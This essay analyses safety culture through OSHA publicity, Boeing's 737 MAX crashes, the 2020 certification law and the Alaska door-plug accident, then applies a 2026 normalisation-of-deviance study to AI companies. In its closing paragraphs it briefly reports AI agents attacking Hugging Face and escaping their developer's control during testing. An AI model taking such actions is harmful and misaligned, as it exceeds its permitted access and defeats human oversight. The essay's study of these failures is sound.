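A press release reaches many employers at once, and Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one release did. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a figure of 40 or more. The figure depends on the method of calculation, but even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

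Employers improved where labour unions were strong but not where unions were weak, which suggests that they feared how their workers would use the news. They did not necessarily think harder about hazards. Johnson added in a 2022 talk that the effect was larger in places with robust local newspapers. Some managers may also have learned from the press releases that OSHA was enforcing rules they had neglected.

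This result supports the weak form of the claim about AI bills more than the strong form. The publicity worked alongside an existing law, and each press release named an employer that inspectors had caught breaking it. The debate over SB 1047 was about what a law should say, and no company had yet broken it. California's suit against OpenAI is a closer match, because it publicly accuses a named company of specific failures.

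Universities might respond less strongly than the employers in Johnson's study, for several reasons. Most of the inspections were of construction sites and factories, and Johnson left out states that run their own safety agencies, including California. Graduate students have less bargaining power than a strong union, and many need a good reference from the professor whose laboratory they would be complaining about. A university may have few comparable laboratories within five kilometres, although chemists follow news of their field from much farther away.

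The penalties also differed. OSHA repeatedly warned in its press releases about fines that any careless employer might face. Harran's case was a single prosecution, and professors could go years without seeing another. It threatened a professor personally with prison, which could frighten colleagues more than a fine that their university would pay. But by 2018 they also knew that it had ended without a trial, a plea or time in prison.

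## Boeing and a law that ordered a review of safety culture

In 2020, after two airliner crashes, the US Congress passed a law that ordered outside experts to find out whether Boeing's safety processes fostered a safety culture and whether its staff put safety above everything else. Legislators usually try to influence safety culture less directly, through rules on equipment, training or reporting.

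In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to faulty data from a sensor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing added the software because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power but left it dependent on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable.

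The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing. The agency lets manufacturers' employees approve designs and inspect parts on its behalf, and more than 1,000 Boeing employees do this work. They are supposed to act independently of the company, but Boeing pays them. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had also overruled agency engineers who raised concerns about the plane's certification.

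### What Congress required

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Three of its provisions bear on safety culture:

- The FAA had to make manufacturers adopt a safety management system, a company-wide routine for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that remedies work. The system had to include a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority.
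- Supervisors at airliner manufacturers could face fines for interfering with employees who act for the FAA, for example by threatening or harassing them.
- The FAA had to convene a panel of experts to review manufacturers that certify parts of their own airliners. In practice this meant Boeing.

The first and third provisions took years to have any effect. The panel did not meet until March 2023. The FAA issued its final rule on safety management systems in April 2024, and Boeing has until 2027 to comply.

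Boeing already had a voluntary system. In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from a formal system, and that voluntary adoption could make regulation unnecessary. In a 2015 settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses, Boeing promised to adopt one. The FAA accepted Boeing's system in December 2020, the month Congress passed the law. The Senate Commerce Committee later argued in a statement that the country needed a system "with teeth".

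### How the panel worked

The experts reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. They spoke to Boeing employees at every level, from line workers to a board member, and to FAA staff. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*, the experts included Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer whose sister died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

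The experts combined documents, surveys and interviews, so one misleading source was less likely to distort the result. But they mostly wrote that "many" or "some" employees held a view, without giving numbers, and they did not compare Boeing with another manufacturer. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The experts also expected Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety, so a lack of evidence counted against the company.

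The review panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) reports that 44 of the recommendations were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, and that the FAA agreed with all of them.

### What employees knew and feared

The experts found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees. Boeing described its reforms since the crashes as a "safety journey", but many employees could not explain the safety programme's purpose or procedures. People in all kinds of jobs doubted that the programme would last.

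Boeing's procedures followed international and American standards, but the experts thought its staff had written them mainly to satisfy regulators. The procedures also kept changing. When Boeing revised its main safety manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as a "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many employees finished their safety training but did not measure what they had learned.

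Some reforms had not changed daily work. Boeing had assigned the engineers who act for the FAA to new supervisors, who were separate from the managers whose designs the engineers check. Some of these engineers had little or no contact with the new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. This is close to paper compliance, although Boeing was still carrying out the change.

The experts thought that the reorganisation had made retaliation less likely but that managers could still punish these engineers through their pay or furlough ranking. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2023* (2023) gives figures from a survey of the engineers that an outside company ran in 2022. Nearly half saw an improvement, but 24.1 per cent worried about retaliation for reporting concerns and 13.9 per cent thought someone had interfered with their work.

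Boeing launched an internal reporting channel, Speak Up, in 2019. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. A good manager might fix a problem faster than a reporting system, but managers did not consistently record what they heard. If three people warned three managers about the same fault, the company might not connect the warnings. The manager who investigated a safety report could also be the one who decided the reporter's pay and promotion.

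Boeing's executives had only a small financial reason to put safety first. In 2022 product safety contributed 5 percentage points to an annual bonus score of 116, or about 4 per cent.

### The door plug as a check on practice

On 5 January 2024, while the experts were finishing their work, a door plug blew off a three-month-old 737 MAX about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an exit that some airlines don't need. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

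In its report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, traced the failure to four missing bolts. In September 2023, someone at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that a supplier could replace damaged rivets. Nobody created the removal record that Boeing's rules required, which would have led to an inspection after the work. The next day, when no member of the specialist door team was on duty, someone closed the plug without the bolts. Investigators never learned who opened or closed it.

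The day before the plug was opened, someone noted in the factory's tracking system that any removal would need a record first. At least one person therefore knew what the rules required, but this attention to the rules was not enough to change practice.

The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases where it applied. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years. The most experienced member of the 24-person door team, who usually opened plugs, was on leave. The other four members whom investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. Boeing had lost experienced staff after it slowed production following the crashes, and again during the pandemic. It then hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing.

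Boeing had many warnings about the removal process. Between 2018 and 2023, the company or the FAA recorded 16 compliance problems involving the instruction. Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024, though some of these may have followed the accident. Boeing began assessing the risk through its safety management system in June 2023, but it did not act quickly enough and had not finished the assessment when the plug blew off.

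The FAA had missed the pattern too. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instruction. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in the agency's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the safety deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

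Production pressure is a plausible cause, since the plane kept moving along the assembly line while it waited for the rivet repair, but the evidence is mixed. Several production workers told investigators that they felt pressure, but most did not consider it excessive, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. The NTSB planned a wider survey of safety culture for October 2024, but a seven-week strike delayed it. When the strike ended, the investigators cancelled the survey because they thought the answers would no longer describe the factory as it was in September 2023.

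Investigators also asked 15 production workers and managers about the safety management system, and none could say what it was. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work. This supports the experts' finding of poor understanding, although someone can build planes carefully without knowing the official terms. The missing record is stronger evidence, but it concerns one plane. Airlines inspected other planes of the same model and found the bolts in place on every one.

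The accident is only a partial test of the 2020 law. The experts had not yet reported, and they had concentrated on people who act for the FAA rather than on assembly workers. The rule on safety management systems was not yet in force, so nearly three years after Congress acted, Boeing's system was still voluntary and nobody outside the company was enforcing it. None of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee such a system. The failure is therefore evidence against relying on a voluntary system more than against the law's eventual requirements.

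### What has changed since

After the accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX, sent more inspectors to its factories and demanded a plan to improve quality. Boeing revised the removal instruction in June 2024 and let only people with extra training start a removal. New door workers must now perform each required task under supervision ten times. A plane with important work unfinished can't move to the next position on the line unless staff assess the risk and plan how to reduce it. Boeing made some of these changes in practice within months, after struggling with the removal instruction for a decade.

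Boeing also stopped work at its main commercial aircraft factories so that more than 70,000 employees could discuss safety and quality. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that these sessions produced over 27,000 comments, suggestions and complaints.

Speak Up reports rose by 220 per cent from 2023 to 2024 and by 2025 had reached nearly four times their 2023 level, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* points out that Boeing did not disclose the number of reports for 2024, so outsiders can't tell how common reporting was to begin with.

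Boeing sees the increase as a sign of growing trust. It had addressed three of the experts' criticisms by making reports more confidential, letting employees track them and no longer assigning them to the reporter's own manager. But the accident, the experts' report and the safety meetings came in the same year and may also have prompted more reports. Employees may also have had more problems to report. Figures on how much faulty work Boeing had to redo would help distinguish between these explanations.

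The survey of engineers and others who act for the FAA is easier to interpret because the question is the same each year. The share who thought someone had interfered with their work fell from 13.9 per cent in 2022 to 12.1 per cent in 2023 and 8.9 per cent in 2024. With roughly 700 replies in the first year and 600 in the last, chance is unlikely to explain the fall. However, the response rate also fell, from 71 per cent in 2022 to 67 per cent in 2024 and 62 per cent in 2025, and people who fear retaliation may be the least willing to reply.

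More than 99 per cent of respondents in 2024 knew how to report interference or where to find out. The EU's code for AI companies treats similar knowledge among staff as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but Boeing's employees knew about Speak Up even when they distrusted it.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who acts for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the colleague had found that the plane did not meet the standards. Congress had tried to stop this kind of pressure in 2020. In October 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to raise 737 MAX production from 38 planes a month to 42.

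In January 2025 Boeing began unannounced product audits at five commercial aircraft sites, in addition to its scheduled ones. Its chief aerospace safety officer, Don Ruhmann, told Aerospace America in 2026 that he oversees a little over 1,200 people. More audits and safety staff give Boeing more chances to find defects, but they don't show whether its planes have fewer defects.

The FAA responded to the NTSB's findings by saying it had fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025), NTSB officials accepted that Boeing and the FAA had both improved but thought they still needed to identify manufacturing risks better. The NTSB also recommended another independent review of Boeing's safety culture, this time covering the whole company.

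### Does culture need more time?

Boeing argues that safety depends on long-term investment and continuous learning. According to FlightGlobal, the company says its recovery requires support from employees throughout the business, especially the mechanics who assemble its planes. Boeing's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes quarterly safety events led by managers and says that buying Spirit AeroSystems, which makes 737 fuselages, will help improve quality.

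The experts partly agreed. They quoted the psychologist James Reason, who thought that a disaster can produce dramatic but often short-lived conversions to safety. In his view, a safety culture "emerges gradually" from practical measures that people keep applying. Training thousands of inexperienced workers takes years, and an employee who has seen colleagues suffer for speaking up won't trust a new reporting channel just because its software is better.

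But eight years before the faulty plane left its factory, Boeing had promised to adopt a safety management system. It also didn't need a new culture to shorten an instruction that its own audits had repeatedly shown people weren't following. Needing time explains the lack of trust well, but it is a weaker explanation for leaving a known problem unresolved.

### Could AI companies follow every process and still drift?

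In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that an AI company could complete every safety process and still move toward a catastrophe. They based this on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to see the practice as normal. Vaughan developed the idea to explain the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch.

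Barkett and colleagues compare Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes and describe four causes of drift. Competition or deadlines make safety work look like an obstacle. Past success seems to prove that a practice is safe. Information gets lost between departments. Regulators come to rely on the companies they oversee. The researchers think all four are present in AI development. For example, companies write their own safety frameworks, run many of the tests themselves and decide whether the results allow a release. A series of releases without a disaster can make the next, more capable model seem safer than it is.

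The door plug accident supports only part of this argument. Workers at Renton skipped two required steps, the removal record and the inspection that should have followed. If they had obeyed the rules, someone would very probably have noticed the missing bolts. The accident is therefore as much evidence for simple procedures and better enforcement as for the claim that procedures can't prevent drift.

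Boeing's managers fit the argument better. When staff broke the removal rules, managers investigated, sent out reminders or revised the instruction, and the FAA accepted the corrections. Each case could be closed properly while the underlying problem continued. The experts' review adds that a safety system can meet official standards even when many employees don't understand it.

Vaughan's idea explains the crashes themselves less well. It describes how well-meaning people can drift into danger, but in 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Drift may explain why other people at Boeing accepted the design, but not the deception. AI companies would need protection against both, and a programme that only encourages staff to speak up would do little about someone who deliberately misleads a regulator.

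Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose organisations that had already failed, and that signs of drift in AI companies are "consistent" with their theory but don't prove it. The Boeing case is limited as a guide to AI in the same way. AI researchers also discuss catastrophic risks far more openly than Boeing's engineers did before the crashes, although the researchers doubt that awareness is enough while commercial pressures remain.

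They propose a test that doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Companies are probably learning if they revise their safety frameworks mainly after discovering something new about risk, and probably drifting if they weaken them mainly when competitors advance. The recent evidence is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, whereas OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its agents attacked Hugging Face that July.

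Boeing's record suggests that repeated minor failures are also worth examining, such as the times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. If staff investigated and closed each incident separately, they could have missed a common cause, as Boeing did with its removal records.
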